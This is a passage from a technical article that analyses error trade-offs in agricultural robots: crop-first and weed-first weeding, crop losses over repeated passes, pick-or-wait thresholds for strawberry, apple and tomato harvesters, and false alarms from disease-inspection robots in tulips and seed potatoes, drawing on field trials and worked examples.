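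| Weed | Leaves it | Kills it |

Crop-first detection is attractive because crop plants look more alike than weeds do. *YOLOX-based blue laser weeding robot in corn field* reports that its detector recognized 92% of corn seedlings and 89% of weeds at 0.2 meters per second. A crop-first machine can also treat weeds that were absent from its training images.

For a machine that can kill the crop, the figure to check is its recall for the crop, which is the share of crop plants it recognizes. *Design and operation of a Peucedani Radix weeding device* presents a sprayer that steers around the seedlings of a medicinal herb. Its recall for the herb is 88.2%, so it fails to recognize about 12 of every 100 crop plants, even though its precision is 98.7%. A machine that strikes everything it doesn't recognize as crop has to recognize at least 99% of the crop to keep losses to 1% per pass.

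Size alone can sometimes distinguish crop from weeds. The laser weeder in *Real-World Deployment of a Dynamic Selective LASER Weeding System Using Multispectral Imagery* (Wane, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats any plant above a size set by the operator as crop. This works because growers had raised the lettuces as seedlings before planting them out, which gave them a head start on the weeds. However, the laser would target a stunted lettuce and spare a large weed.

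A weed-first machine should be judged by how many crop plants its detector mistakes for weeds. Overall precision doesn't measure this, because it counts a clod and a crop plant as the same mistake. In the Dutch test, 12% of the potato detections were soil, rocks or other weeds, and spraying those killed no beets. *Assessing the Capability of YOLO- and Transformer-Based Object Detectors* (Allmendinger, Peteinatos and colleagues, 2025) relies on overall precision when it recommends one detector, with a precision of about 82%, for uses where false positives are critical.

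Field trials haven't yet shown either design to be better. In *A comparative applied analysis of six robotic-assisted weeding systems in sugar beets*, Kimmel, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) ran machines of both kinds once through German beet fields in 2024, in dry soil with many weeds. The Robovator hoe, which recognizes beets, and the Farming GT hoe, which recognizes weeds, both use blades that move in and out of the row. They controlled up to 80% of the weeds there, compared with 67% for broadcast herbicide.

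The Farming GT uprooted 5.5% of the beets, the highest loss in the trial, so a weed-first design does not guarantee low crop loss. The two hoes also differ in blades, speed and reaction time, any of which could explain the loss. Hoeing buried up to 33% of the beets without killing them.

*Comparing a camera-AI-controlled inter- and intrarow weeding system* (2025) reports a two-season Swiss comparison in which an AI-guided weeder achieved nearly 90% weed control within the row but damaged 25% of the crop. A camera-guided hoe that works only between the rows still achieved over 75% control within the row. On these figures, the simpler hoe is the better choice unless the extra weeds it leaves are very costly.

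### Does the rice veto protect the rice?

In *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor*, the paddy prototype's software draws a box around each rice plant it recognizes with high confidence and treats everything outside the boxes as possible weeds.

The veto mentioned earlier applies even to low-confidence rice labels, but it can't protect a rice plant that the detector doesn't label as rice. Suppose the detector recognizes 90 of 100 rice plants. A machine that sprays every plant without a rice label would target the other 10. If it instead sprayed only plants it recognized as weeds, and mistook 5% of those 10 for weeds, it would hit an average of 0.5 rice plants.

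The prototype has never sprayed a field, so its real losses are unknown. On a second set of images, only 5.6% of the boxes drawn by its main rice detector overlapped a labeled rice box by at least a quarter. The designers attribute much of this poor result to differences in labeling. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the veto on difficult cases, such as young rice that resembles wild grass, or set a limit on how much rice the machine may spray.

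Another flaw in the written rule is that it requires a rice score above 0.5 before the machine may spray, but also forbids spraying anything labeled rice. If the programmers followed that wording exactly, a machine with a detector trained only on rice would never spray.

Another part of the design could protect the rice better. A laser scanner locates the crop rows, and the software looks for weeds only in the strips between them. Rice in the rows is then safe even if the camera misses it, provided the scanner and camera agree to within a few centimeters. However, this method would leave any weeds within the rows. The designers assume that weeds can't grow there, which isn't true of crops in general. In untreated beet plots, Kimmel and colleagues counted 17 to 30 weeds per square meter within the rows, about as many as between them.

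### Safety margins and growing points

Many machines need a safety margin, a zone around each crop plant where the tool may not strike. This margin must allow for the width of the tool, errors in locating the plant and any delay that the controls don't correct. The Farming GT hoe, for example, takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to react. If the delay varied over that whole range, the blade's position would be uncertain by 7 centimeters at the hoe's top speed of 2.5 kilometers per hour, but by only 1.4 centimeters at its lowest speed.

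Weeds inside the margin survive. The German beets stood 18 centimeters apart, and the researchers counted a strip 10 centimeters wide as the row. A margin extending 2 centimeters from the center of each beet covers 7% of that strip, and a 4-centimeter margin covers 28%. If the weeds are evenly spread, doubling the margin therefore leaves four times as many weeds.

A second tool can treat the weeds in the margin around the crop. Wane and colleagues built a machine that uses a laser on weeds within 20 millimeters of a lettuce and glyphosate on those farther away. This keeps herbicide off the lettuce, but the laser takes half a second per weed, which limits the machine to about 0.1 meters per second.

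The margin also has to account for how damage spreads. In the webinar *From Conventional to Connected*, Besancon and Sosnoskie (2025) describe an electric weeder that kills weeds by touching them with a charged bar. In dry, sandy soil, the current ran from a weed through the roots of red beets on either side and killed them too. Weeds just outside the row sometimes died without harm to the beets. A colleague's trial in Michigan carrots found some leaf injury but no root damage or yield loss.

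Lasers need less room because they aim at the growing point, the tissue from which new leaves form. *Laser weeding* explains that heating this tissue can kill a young plant. A shot that hits only a leaf may leave the weed alive, so poor aim can cause a false negative even when the detector correctly identifies the weed. The lettuce machine uses the center of the weed's outline as the growing point. When a stem is too thin to appear in the image, the software detects the leaves separately and aims at each one.

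The beam can also hit crop plants on its way to a weed, as happened on the Wisconsin farm when wind bent the onions over. The manufacturer corrected the software within five minutes of a text message. The laser fired at up to a million weeds per acre, so if one shot in a thousand hit an onion, it would hit up to 1,000 onions per acre.

### Laser trials in New Jersey and New York

In 2024, weed scientists Thierry Besançon of Rutgers and Lynn Sosnoskie of Cornell ran three trials of a commercial laser weeder in beet, spinach and pea. They compared it with untreated plots and the herbicides S-metolachlor, bentazon and phenmedipham at label rates. According to Rutgers' *Blast Them*, a trained technician operated the machine, a demonstration unit from Carbon Robotics. The results appeared in *Pest Management Science*, and *Lasers match common herbicides at zapping weeds* (2025) reproduces the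 abstract.

The laser controlled upright annual weeds, including common lambsquarters and common ragweed, at least as well as the herbicides did. In New York it was less effective on purslane, which kept emerging, and on annual grasses, whose growing points are harder for the beam to reach. Compared with no treatment, laser weeding reduced the number of weeds by at least 66% and their total mass at the end of the season by at least 97%, so the weeds that remained must have been mostly small.

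Crop injury was low. The abstract reports stunting of no more than 1%, while the researchers' 2026 summary reports injury of about 1% in peas and 2% to 3% in spinach and beets, which may include damage other than stunting. Neither source reports how many crop plants died, so these percentages don't directly give the chance of losing a plant on each pass.

Crop mass was at least 30% higher where the laser replaced herbicides, partly because the herbicides had injured the crop. In the New York spinach plots, heavy rain and then heat hardened the soil, and seedlings treated with herbicide struggled to break through. Plots with laser weeding alone yielded 39% to 56% more. The advantage could be much smaller in a season without such weather.

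Aiming the herbicide can also spare the crop. In 2025, Besancon and Sosnoskie tested a Verdant Robotics sprayer, which targets single weeds, in New Jersey spinach. It caused 3% stunting, compared with 40% when they broadcast the same herbicide in hot weather. Weed control was similar where both treatments followed a residual herbicide.

A simpler sprayer that reacts to any green plant caused less injury than a banded spray in grapes but more in blueberries. Blueberry bushes renew themselves with shoots from the base, and the sprayer sprayed those shoots along with the weeds.

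### Crop losses over repeated passes

A laser leaves nothing in the soil to stop new weeds, so growers need several passes, and each one can kill more of the crop. If every pass kills 1% of the plants still standing, the share left after three passes is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9703

The grower loses 2.97% of the stand. That is about 3,150 plants per hectare at the German trial's sowing rate of 106,000 beets per hectare, if every seed came up. Three passes at the Farming GT's loss of 5.5% per pass would remove 15.6%. A grower who can accept a 5% loss over three passes needs a machine that kills no more than 1.7% of the beets on each pass.

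Later passes also have fewer weeds to kill. Suppose a field has 100 weeds for every 100 lettuces, no new weeds emerge, and each pass kills 80% of the weeds and 1% of the lettuces. At 5 cents per weed and 50 cents per lettuce:

| Pass | Weeds killed | Value of killing them | Cost of lettuces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | $4.00 | $0.50 |
| Second | 16 | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| Third | 3.2 | $0.16 | $0.49 |

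The third pass loses money even before fuel and labor. It would be worthwhile only if new seedlings raised the count above about 12 weeds per 100 lettuces. Growers should therefore count weeds before each pass rather than follow a fixed schedule.

The loss may change from one pass to the next. If the software keeps mistaking the same small plants for weeds, the first pass kills most of them and later passes do less damage. Losses could instead rise as the crop's leaves spread over the weeds.

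The best evidence on repeated laser passes comes from the Wisconsin onions, grown in commercial plots about half a mile long. After four passes, Colquhoun found little difference in the number of onions compared with the standard herbicide program, and yields were up to 31% higher with the newer tools. If each pass killed 1% of the crop, four passes would remove 3.9% of the onions. That loss could be hard to distinguish from ordinary field variation, especially if the herbicides also killed a few plants. To measure it, a grower can mark lengths of row and count the crop plants before and after each pass, with an untreated strip to show natural losses. Even with 1,000 marked plants, a true loss rate of 1% could easily produce a count of 4 to 17 dead plants.

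## Deciding which fruit a harvesting robot should pick

A weeding robot that passes over a weed will usually meet it again on the next pass, and the same is true of a harvesting robot that passes over a strawberry. But the strawberry's value changes between visits. If it was unripe, it is now worth more, and if it was ripe, it may have rotted. A harvesting robot can make four errors:

| Error | What the grower loses | Can a later pass repair it? |
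|---|---|---|
| Picking an unripe fruit (false positive) | What the fruit would have sold for once ripe | No |
| Taking a neighboring fruit by accident (by-catch) | The same, if the neighbor was unripe | No |
| Leaving a ripe fruit (false negative) | Little at first, then the whole fruit if it rots | Yes, for a few days |
| Bruising a fruit | Part or all of its price | No |

Bruising and by-catch can happen even when the camera classifies every fruit correctly, so a stricter ripeness rule doesn't prevent them. The robot in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) had a successful pick rate of 56% in orchard tests, against a target of 80%. Its hand sometimes struck neighboring kiwifruit while rising or turning, or pulled so hard that the canopy shook and other fruit fell.

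### Why a doubtful berry can wait

Strawberries are non-climacteric, so they don't keep ripening properly after harvest. *Yellow Pitahaya (Selenicereus megalanthus Haw.)*, a review of a tropical fruit, gives the general rule that how ripe such fruit is when eaten depends on how ripe it was when picked. Apples and tomatoes do ripen off the plant, so picking them slightly early is a less serious error.

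*Identification of Organic Volatile Markers Associated with Aroma during Maturation* classes strawberries from a Mexican field as 80% red 41 to 42 days after flowering and fully red at 43 to 44 days, so a berry that is 80% red needs about two more days on the plant. California crews return to a field every three or four days (Delbridge and Zukoff, 2023, *In-field Food Waste in California Strawberry Production*), so most berries of doubtful ripeness that are left unpicked will be ripe by the next visit.

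Waiting too long to pick wastes fruit and feeds pests. The spotted wing drosophila, a fly that infests ripening berries, can have ten generations a year, and each female can lay 350 eggs. *Cultural Control of Drosophila suzukii in Small Fruit* reports that picking raspberries every one or two days, instead of every three, reduced infestation by up to 60%. *Population Dynamics of Spotted Wing Drosophila* found that harvesting Maine's wild blueberries early avoids the flies but takes immature fruit. It also found that the loss from immature fruit shrinks as the season goes on, while the risk of infestation grows.

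### Pick, wait or look again

In this invented example, a ripe strawberry sells for 10 cents and an unripe one for nothing. An unripe berry needs two more days to ripen, and a ripe berry loses 1.5 cents of expected value each day it stays on the plant.

If the next pass is four days away, a ripe berry left on the plant will be worth 4 cents by then, so leaving it loses 6 cents. A berry that is unripe now will by then have been ripe for two days and be worth 7 cents, so picking it now loses 7 cents. The threshold formula gives 7 / (7 + 6), or 0.54.

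| Days to the next pass | Loss from leaving a ripe berry | Loss from picking an unripe berry | Lowest chance of ripeness worth picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 cents | 10 cents | 0.77 |
| 4 | 6 cents | 7 cents | 0.54 |
| 6 | 9 cents | 4 cents | 0.31 |

A berry with an even chance of being ripe should stay on the plant if the robot returns in two or four days, but should be picked if it returns in six. On the last pass of the season, an unripe berry can't be left to ripen for a later pass, so the only reasons to leave it are the picking time and the harm it would do in the box.

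The table assumes that the next pass picks every berry left behind. If it picks only 57% of them, waiting is worth less and the four-day threshold falls to 0.34. A robot that misses a lot of fruit should therefore pick earlier than a thorough one. The best threshold probably lies between 0.34 and the table's four-day figure, because a berry the robot has already detected is easier to find again than the average berry.

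The third option is to look again. If passes are four days apart, a second look that costs 1 cent and always shows whether the fruit is ripe is worthwhile when the chance that it is ripe is between 0.17 and 0.86. Even a 3-cent look would sometimes be worthwhile, whereas the most a second look could cost and still be worthwhile for the soybean sprayer was just under 1 cent.

In *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a second ripeness check to their robot, HarvestFlex, after it grips a berry and before it snaps the berry off. The robot has a soft inflatable gripper with a small camera at its base. If two frames in a row show an unripe berry, the gripper opens and the arm moves on. The robot can therefore use a lower threshold for reaching for a berry than it would need if it picked every berry it gripped.

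The software that judges the gripper images made no errors on 337 validation images. Only 116 of them showed unripe berries, so it could still miss up to about 2.5% of unripe berries, and more on another farm or variety.

HarvestFlex also scores ripeness on a scale from 0 to 1.1, and the operator can set the minimum ripeness for picking. This ripeness threshold is separate from the decision threshold, which is the minimum probability that a berry is that ripe. The score is off by 0.04 on average, so if the errors follow a bell curve, a berry scored 0.82 has about a 66% chance that its true ripeness is above 0.80. A robot that picks every berry scored above 0.80 is in effect using a decision threshold of 0.5, however many days remain until the next pass.

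Cameras may be least reliable on nearly mature berries, for which the decision to pick is closest. In a field that had supplied no training images, Zixuan He's (2024) vision system had an average precision of 90% for mature strawberries and 89% for immature ones, but 82% for nearly mature ones. Sensing by touch could help. *Handle with care* (Nutt, 2026) describes a Cornell gripper that estimates a strawberry's ripeness from its stiffness before twisting it off. Sensing by touch would be more useful for fruit whose color reveals little about ripeness, such as avocados.

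### Does a second pass miss the same berries?

SHIVAA is a German research robot that picks strawberries in open fields. Its developers tested it on several commercial plantations in 2024 and 2025. It picked 57% of the available berries in one pass and 81% in two. It damaged 8% of the berries it picked and had 8 cases of by-catch per 100 berries picked.

If every berry had a 57% chance on each pass, regardless of what happened on the first, two passes would pick

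1 − 0.43² = 81.5%

The actual result is almost the same. This is surprising, because a berry hidden under leaves on the first pass should often still be hidden on the second.

The robot's other results allow a rough check. SHIVAA succeeded in 71% of its picking attempts, so if it tried each berry at most once per pass, it must have tried about 80 of every 100 berries to pick 57. If it could never find the other 20, two passes would pick 80 × (1 − 0.29²), or 73 berries, 8 fewer than it actually picked. Some of the berries it missed at first must therefore have become easier to find, perhaps because the first pass moved leaves or removed fruit in front of them.

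The published results don't include the number of berries. In a trial with fewer than about 100 berries, chance could explain the difference between 73% and 81%. A better test would tag individual berries and record which ones each pass misses. If the robot keeps missing the same berries, another pass is a poor use of time.

Damage and by-catch reduce the value of both passes. Of 100 available berries, two passes would pick 81, about 75 of them undamaged, with six or seven cases of by-catch. If the neighboring berries caught this way were all unripe and worth 7 cents each, by-catch would add about half a cent to the cost of every pick.

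### Moving the leaves

Another way to reduce misses is to uncover the fruit. Washington State University's *Researchers design robot that can pick hidden strawberries* describes a robot with a fan that blows leaves aside. In outdoor trials, the robot picked 58% of the ripe fruit without the fan and 74% with it. According to ASME's *Strawberry Picking Using AI Vision, Silicone Fingers, and a Fan*, the idea came from watching growers sweep leaves aside by hand.

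The fan cut the share of missed berries from 42% to 26%. A lower threshold could not have helped with fully hidden berries, because they produce no detection to accept. It would also have made the robot pick more unripe fruit, which moving leaves does not do. For crops whose fruit is hidden by leaves, improving the view is therefore likely to help more than changing the threshold.

Some of the gain may come from better access rather than better information, since the moving air also clears a path for the gripper. The accounts of the trial don't include a count of unripe or damaged berries. In his dissertation on the robot, *Efforts Towards Effective Robotic Strawberry Harvesting*, Zixuan He calls the two figures picking success rates, so they may be shares of attempted picks rather than of all the ripe fruit in the field. The robot took 20 seconds per berry, compared with five or six for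 a person.

### How much human pickers leave

Human pickers also leave a lot of ripe fruit. Delbridge and Zukoff report counts from commercial strawberry farms in California. Assistants counted the berries on marked plants before the crew arrived. After the crew left, they either counted again or picked what remained. In 2019, crews left an average of 39% of the ripe berries in beds with four rows of plants. In 2020, they left 30% in four-row beds and 12% in two-row beds.

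Many of the berries that the 2019 crews left were too small, misshapen or damaged to sell fresh. The crews left 58% of those and only 20% of the marketable ones. SHIVAA left 43% after one pass, which is close to the crews' overall share, but the results don't specify whether its count includes unmarketable berries. If it doesn't, one pass leaves about twice as much good fruit as the crews did, and two passes leave about the same amount.

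Farms usually pay pickers by the tray, so pickers lose time when they search for hidden berries, while the farm bears the cost of the rot and flies from berries they miss. Growers may still prefer this to paying for slower work. The founder of DailyRobotics, an Israeli startup, says picking can cost $43,000 per acre per year in California (AgFunderNews, *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race*). Delbridge and Zukoff estimate that crews left about 200 million pounds of saleable berries in the state's fields in 2020. Growers told them that losses on this scale were a surprise.

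The layout of the plants affects both people and robots. The share of fruit that crews left behind was 16 percentage points lower in two-row beds than in four-row beds, after adjusting for the year and the time of season. That share rose by almost two points a week as the plants grew bushier. *Damage–Safety Trade-Offs in the Transition of Apple Harvesting Methods* cites success rates for apple-picking robots of 82.4% in well-pruned young orchards and 65.2% in older ones. A fair comparison between a robot and a crew therefore requires both to pick in the same field in the same week.

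### What recent trials leave out

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Foundation Model-Based Apple Ripeness and Size Estimation for Selective Harvesting* that existing robots often pick every apple they can see and reach, whether or not it is ripe. The unripe apples then go to processors at a much lower price. To train a more selective robot, the researchers labeled 16,257 apples as ripe or unripe by color and date. Most of the images came from one day in July and one in October, so they probably include few borderline apples.

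In *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance*, Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues (2026) report an 80% success rate over 1,738 attempts in two Washington orchards. The rate leaves out apples that the robot never tried to pick, and the researchers didn't count unripe ones. After a month in cold storage, 2.4% to 4.9% of the robot-picked apples had bruises, compared with 1.3% of those picked by hand. Between 12% and 19% of the robot-picked apples had punctures, compared with 6.5% of the hand-picked ones, and a third of the robot-picked apples had lost their stems. The abstract mentions the bruises but not the punctures or lost stems.

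Damage also depended on the variety. In a separate test in Michigan, 98% of robot-picked EverCrisp apples earned the top US grade, about the same as apples picked by hand and sent through the robot's conveyors. For Pink Lady, the share was 85% for the robot and 99% for hand picking. The threshold for picking should be higher for Pink Lady than for EverCrisp because the robot is more likely to damage the fruit.

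Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Edge-deployable greenhouse tomato cluster harvesting robot* that their robot harvested 473 of 500 tomato clusters and damaged 5.3% of those inspected. A harvest counted as successful if the robot detected, cut and delivered the cluster without dropping it or needing help, so picking an unripe cluster could count as a success.

The tomato robot judged maturity correctly 92.3% of the time, but the paper doesn't report how many errors were unripe clusters called ripe. Suppose, for illustration, that picking an unripe cluster loses $1 and leaving a ripe one until the next pass loses 20 cents. The 7.7 errors per 100 clusters could then cost from $1.54 to $7.70. Meng and colleagues chose their detector for its higher recall, because a robot can't harvest a cluster it doesn't detect. That is a good reason only if the detector doesn't also lead the robot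 to cut many more unripe clusters, since cutting can't be undone.

The evidence for peppers is weaker. The robot in *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026) picked 30 of 47 green peppers hung on artificial plants indoors. In 13 of the 17 failures, the cutter missed the stem by a small vertical distance, so changing the decision threshold would not have prevented them.

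None of these trials reports both how much unripe fruit was picked and how much ripe fruit was left. The 2019 method from California could measure both, because the assistants counted underripe and ripe berries before and after each harvest. The published results cover only the ripe berries, so the crews' rate of unripe picks is also unknown.

### Taste, shelf life and rejected loads

Early picking gives consumers less flavorful fruit. Strawberries gain sugar and lose acid as they ripen. *Profiles of Volatile and Phenolic Compounds as Markers of Ripening Stage* compares half-red and red berries of one variety and finds that aroma compounds increased with ripeness. Other factors also affect flavor. In *Strawberry Flavor*, tasters rated one variety at about 36 early in the season and 17 five weeks later, on a scale from −100 to 100. A stricter ripeness threshold is unlikely to make up for a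 decline like that.

Riper berries also spoil sooner. *Light Quality and Sucrose-Regulated Detached Ripening of Strawberry* notes that growers pick strawberries when the fruit is fully mature, easily injured and prone to fungal infection. A farm that sells its fruit on site can therefore set a higher ripeness threshold than one that ships it across the country.

Some damage appears only after the sale, so inspecting fruit only on the day of harvest would miss it. In *Optimization of a bionic end-effector for automated cherry tomato harvesting*, a robot picked 88 tomatoes in 100 attempts by pulling them off. The texture of 20 had changed after three days, and of 35 after seven. The paper reports damage rates of 20% and 35%, which are shares of all attempts. As shares of the tomatoes picked, they are 23% and 40%. Some of the change may be ordinary aging.

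Buyers judge boxes and loads, not single berries. A one-pound box holds about 18 strawberries of 25 grams each. If 8% of the berries are damaged, as in the SHIVAA trials, and nobody sorts them, 78% of boxes will contain at least one damaged berry.

Under a hypothetical rule, a buyer checks 100 berries from each load and rejects the load if more than 10 are damaged or unripe. If 8% of the berries were damaged and none were unripe, the buyer would reject about 18% of loads. If another 2% were unripe, the buyer would reject 42%. Near the buyer's limit, an unripe berry can cost the grower far more than its own price because it can cause the whole load to be rejected. At the 4% bruising rate that DailyRobotics claims for its harvester, and with no unripe berries, the buyer would reject fewer than 1% of loads, so the robot could pick more berries that might be unripe.

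## Setting the alarm level of inspection robots

A seed potato grower can lose the certified grade for an entire lot because of a few virus-infected plants. Growers therefore walk their fields several times a season to remove sick plants, and several Dutch companies now build robots to find them.

Unlike an obstacle alarm, which stops the machine, an inspection alarm does no harm until someone or something acts on it, so its threshold should depend on what happens next. When the tulip robot from H2L, a company in Delft, detects a virus, a needle sprays Roundup on the leaf, according to Mechaman's *H2L Robotics*. PotatoPro's *Dutch Seed Potato Industry Unveils AI-Powered Autonomous Robot* (2026) describes an H2L potato robot that only marks the suspect plant and its neighbors on either side with white lime, after which workers pull plants by hand. A false alarm therefore kills a healthy tulip,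 but in potatoes it may waste only a few seconds of a worker's time. All else being equal, the tulip robot needs a higher threshold.

### What an alarm means when disease is rare

Suppose 1% of plants are sick, and a robot flags 95% of the sick plants and 5% of the healthy ones. (In medical terms, its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%.) Among 10,000 plants, it flags 95 of the 100 sick ones and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are right.

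If b is the base rate, R the recall and F the share of healthy plants flagged, then

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − b) / b × F / R

The same robot gives very different results in fields with more or less disease:

| Sick plants | True alarms per 10,000 plants | False alarms per 10,000 plants | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
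| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

These error rates are realistic. In *Eindrapportage werkpakket veld*, a 2023 report from Wageningen University & Research, van Vilsteren, Hageraats and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of plants in a well-kept tulip field may show symptoms. Even their best models for analyzing reflected light at many wavelengths flagged at least 5% of healthy tulips. The researchers, too, estimate about five false alarms for every true one, and warn that removing every flagged tulip would destroy a considerable part of the healthy crop.

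Alarms also become less reliable as workers remove sick plants. If workers pull all 590 flagged plants, only 5 sick ones remain. A second pass with the same error rates would flag about 470 healthy plants to find those 5. When 1% of plants are sick, the robot would have to flag fewer than 1% of the healthy ones for half its alarms to be right.

Developers usually test on fields with far more disease than a farm would tolerate, because they need enough sick plants to learn from. Kamp, van der Meer and colleagues (2024), in *AGROS Disease Control Seed Potatoes*, trained a model on four years of Dutch images, more than 40% of which showed sick plants. It missed 34.3% of the sick plants and flagged 9.8% of the healthy ones. With that mix of images, about five alarms in six would be right. If only 1% of plants were sick and the error rates stayed the same, only 6% of alarms would be right, or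 about 15 false alarms for each true one. The report uses "false positive" for both kinds of error in different places, so readers should check which plants each percentage refers to.

Overall accuracy, the share of all plants classified correctly, doesn't show this problem. Kamp and colleagues' model was 79% accurate on its test images and would be about 90% accurate in a field with 1% sick plants, but a robot that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate in the same field. Potato News Today's *‘AgriScout’ robot shows strong potential for PVY detection in Canadian potato fields* (2025) reports 85% detection accuracy for a robot that looks for potato virus Y, and Akkerwijzer's *Groningse selectierobot moet pootgoedteelt gezond en toekomstbestendig maken* reports 80% to 90% certainty for another robot on two potato varieties. A grower can't work out the number of false alarms from either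 figure.

The number of alarms matters because someone has to deal with each one. At a spacing of 33 by 75 centimeters, a hectare holds about 40,000 potato plants, so a robot that flags 5% of the healthy ones raises about 2,000 false alarms. Checking them at ten seconds each takes 5.6 hours per pass, almost as much as the average of 6.2 hours per hectare that Dutch growers now spend on selection over the whole season.

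### Checking before removing

One solution is to use two detectors in sequence. Van Vilsteren and colleagues suggest setting a color camera to flag nearly every plant with symptoms, despite many false alarms, and then analyzing only the flagged plants at many wavelengths. They haven't tested the combination.

If the second detector also had 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the camera's, it would confirm 90 of the 95 sick plants and only 25 of the 495 healthy ones. The share of alarms that are correct would rise from 16% to 78%, while overall recall would fall from 95% to 90%. Lowering the camera's threshold could restore some of the lost recall.

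The weak point is the assumption that the two detectors make errors independently. Symptoms of Tulip virus X can resemble hail damage, bits of straw or drops of condensation, and a leaf with hail damage might mislead both detectors. If the second detector repeated 30% of the camera's false alarms, only 38% of the remaining alarms would be right.

A person can also check the alarms. A perfect check is worth paying for only if it costs less than the expected loss from acting without it. With 16% of alarms right and tulips worth 10 euro cents each (an invented price), removing a flagged plant unchecked loses 8.4 cents on average. At the labor cost that Kamp and colleagues use, €32.50 an hour, 8.4 cents pays for about nine seconds of work. Users of the handheld light meter in the Dutch tulip trials have to bend over the bed for about ten seconds per plant, so checking a tulip this way would cost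 more than removing it unchecked. For a potato plant worth 60 cents (also invented), a check could take nearly a minute and still be worth its cost.

This comparison assumes that removing every flagged plant is better than leaving them all. At these error rates, that is true if missing one infection is worse than removing about five healthy plants.

Checking adds the least work when the worker has to visit the plant anyway, as with the lime marks. But it helps only if the worker can recognize the disease. Growers told Kamp and colleagues that they wouldn't mind sending unqualified workers to take out marked plants in the early years. Those workers would probably pull whatever the robot had marked, including healthy neighboring plants. The robot would then need a higher threshold than one whose alarms go to a trained inspector.

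Even a trained inspector may become less careful after many false alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Suppose a robot flags 95% of sick plants, but the inspector starts to hurry and wrongly dismisses 20% of the sick plants it flags. Together they would remove only 76% of the sick plants. A grower can measure how often the inspector misses sick plants by marking some already known to be sick and counting how many the inspector confirms.

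Checking alarms can't find diseased plants that never triggered one. Finding them requires another look at the plants the robot passed over. In *Remote Human-Robot Interaction In Greenhouses via Virtual Reality* (2026), a remote inspection found disease on 6 of 8 diseased plants. A repeat inspection found one of the two missed plants but not the other. Growers suggested to Kamp and colleagues that rechecking only the plants that scored just below the threshold would take less work.

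### Robots and human inspectors

The fairest comparisons use a laboratory test to determine which plants are infected, because inspectors make mistakes too. van Doorn, Baltissen and colleagues, in *Ziekzoekrobot nadert ziekzoeker* (2011), did this for tulip breaking virus, which aphids spread. They report the share of infected tulips that experienced inspectors and a camera robot found:

| Variety and year | Inspectors | Robot |
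|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, 2009 | 39% | 25% |
| Barcelona, 2010 | 52% | 27% |
| Prinses Irene, 2010 | 78% | 25% |
| Yokohama, 2011 | 100% | 83% |

The robot had better cameras and lighting by 2011, but the inspectors' score also jumped, so that year's test was probably easier. It was a small trial of widely spaced tulips, in which the inspectors wrongly called 12% of healthy tulips sick and the robot 9%.

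Whether the inspectors did better than the robot depends on how much a missed infection costs compared with removing a healthy plant. At those rates, in a field of 10,000 tulips with 1% infected, the inspectors would find 17 more infected plants than the robot and flag 297 more healthy ones. If growers removed every flagged plant, the inspectors would be the better choice only if a missed infection cost more than about 17 healthy tulips, before counting wages. Inspectors who expect little disease may flag fewer healthy plants, which would make the comparison more favorable to them.

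*Automatic detection of tulip breaking virus (TBV) in tulip fields* (2014) reports that the robot came close to the experts' scores again in 2012. A decade later, van Vilsteren and colleagues' color-camera model found only 40% of the symptoms that people had marked in images, and about 60% of its detections were wrong. The share of sick plants found could be higher, because one detected symptom is enough to flag a plant and each plant appears in several images. Growers often assume that an average inspector finds 50% of infected tulips. Neither people nor cameras can find infected tulips that show no visible symptoms.

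Polder, Blok and colleagues (2019), in *Potato Virus Y Detection in Seed Potatoes Using Deep Learning*, tested a tractor-mounted camera that records many wavelengths. They drove it over two rows with 21 infected plants and 350 healthy ones. On June 27, 2017, it found 19 of the infected plants and flagged 17 healthy ones. Six days later, it found 18 infected plants and flagged 38 healthy ones.

Polder and colleagues compare their camera's recall with a figure of 93% for Dutch government inspectors, but the two were measured against different references. The inspectors' figure comes from an unpublished comparison with laboratory tests, while the camera was scored against an inspector's judgment. An infected plant that the camera found but the inspector missed would therefore count as a false alarm. With only 21 infected plants, the June result is also compatible with a true recall from about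 70% to 99%.

Of the 55 false alarms over the two days, 35 were for plants next to an infected one. Polder and colleagues attribute many of these to positioning errors and leave them out of the precision figures in their abstract. Excluding them is reasonable if an inspector goes to each alarm and checks the surrounding plants. A robot that removes plants automatically would remove the healthy neighbor and might leave the infected plant in place.

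H2L's robots already sometimes treat a healthy tulip that stands close to an infected one, according to Future Farming's *Fine-tuning the tulip selection robot remains ongoing* (2024). The developers were training an extra camera near the treatment tool to recognize the virus too, which would add a check just before the spray. Users also complained of poor detection in some varieties. Growers are buying the machines anyway, partly because skilled labor is scarce and expensive. In early 2024, 43 were at work, and van de Weijer, in *From novelty to necessity*, puts total sales at 139.

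Potato robots are at an earlier stage. At the 2026 demonstration, H2L's developers rated their robot's detection as equal to a beginner inspector's. PotatoPro's *Croptimal Launches Tractor-Mounted Croptiscan 3000 for AI-Based Seed Potato Disease Detection* (2026) reports that another Dutch company, Croptimal, launched a tractor-mounted detector for smaller growers in September 2026. Differences between varieties are still a problem here too, and the accuracy of Kamp and colleagues' model fell to 74% on a field with 200 varieties.

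### Why an early miss costs more

An infected plant is a source of virus for its neighbors, so the harm from missing it depends on how long it stays in the field. Insecticides do little against potato virus Y, because aphids often pass it on before they die. A newly infected tulip usually shows no symptoms until the following season, so the grower usually can't correct this year's spread until then.

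A simple model shows how this adds up for bulbs that the grower replants each year. Suppose each missed plant infects one other during the season, and each detected plant comes out before it infects any. If inspectors find half the sick plants, every missed plant and its one new infection replace the two that were there before, and the number stays constant. Starting from 100 sick plants, the number after five seasons depends heavily on recall:

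| Sick plants found each season | Change per season | Sick plants after five seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +20% | 249 |
| 50% | none | 100 |
| 60% | −20% | 33 |

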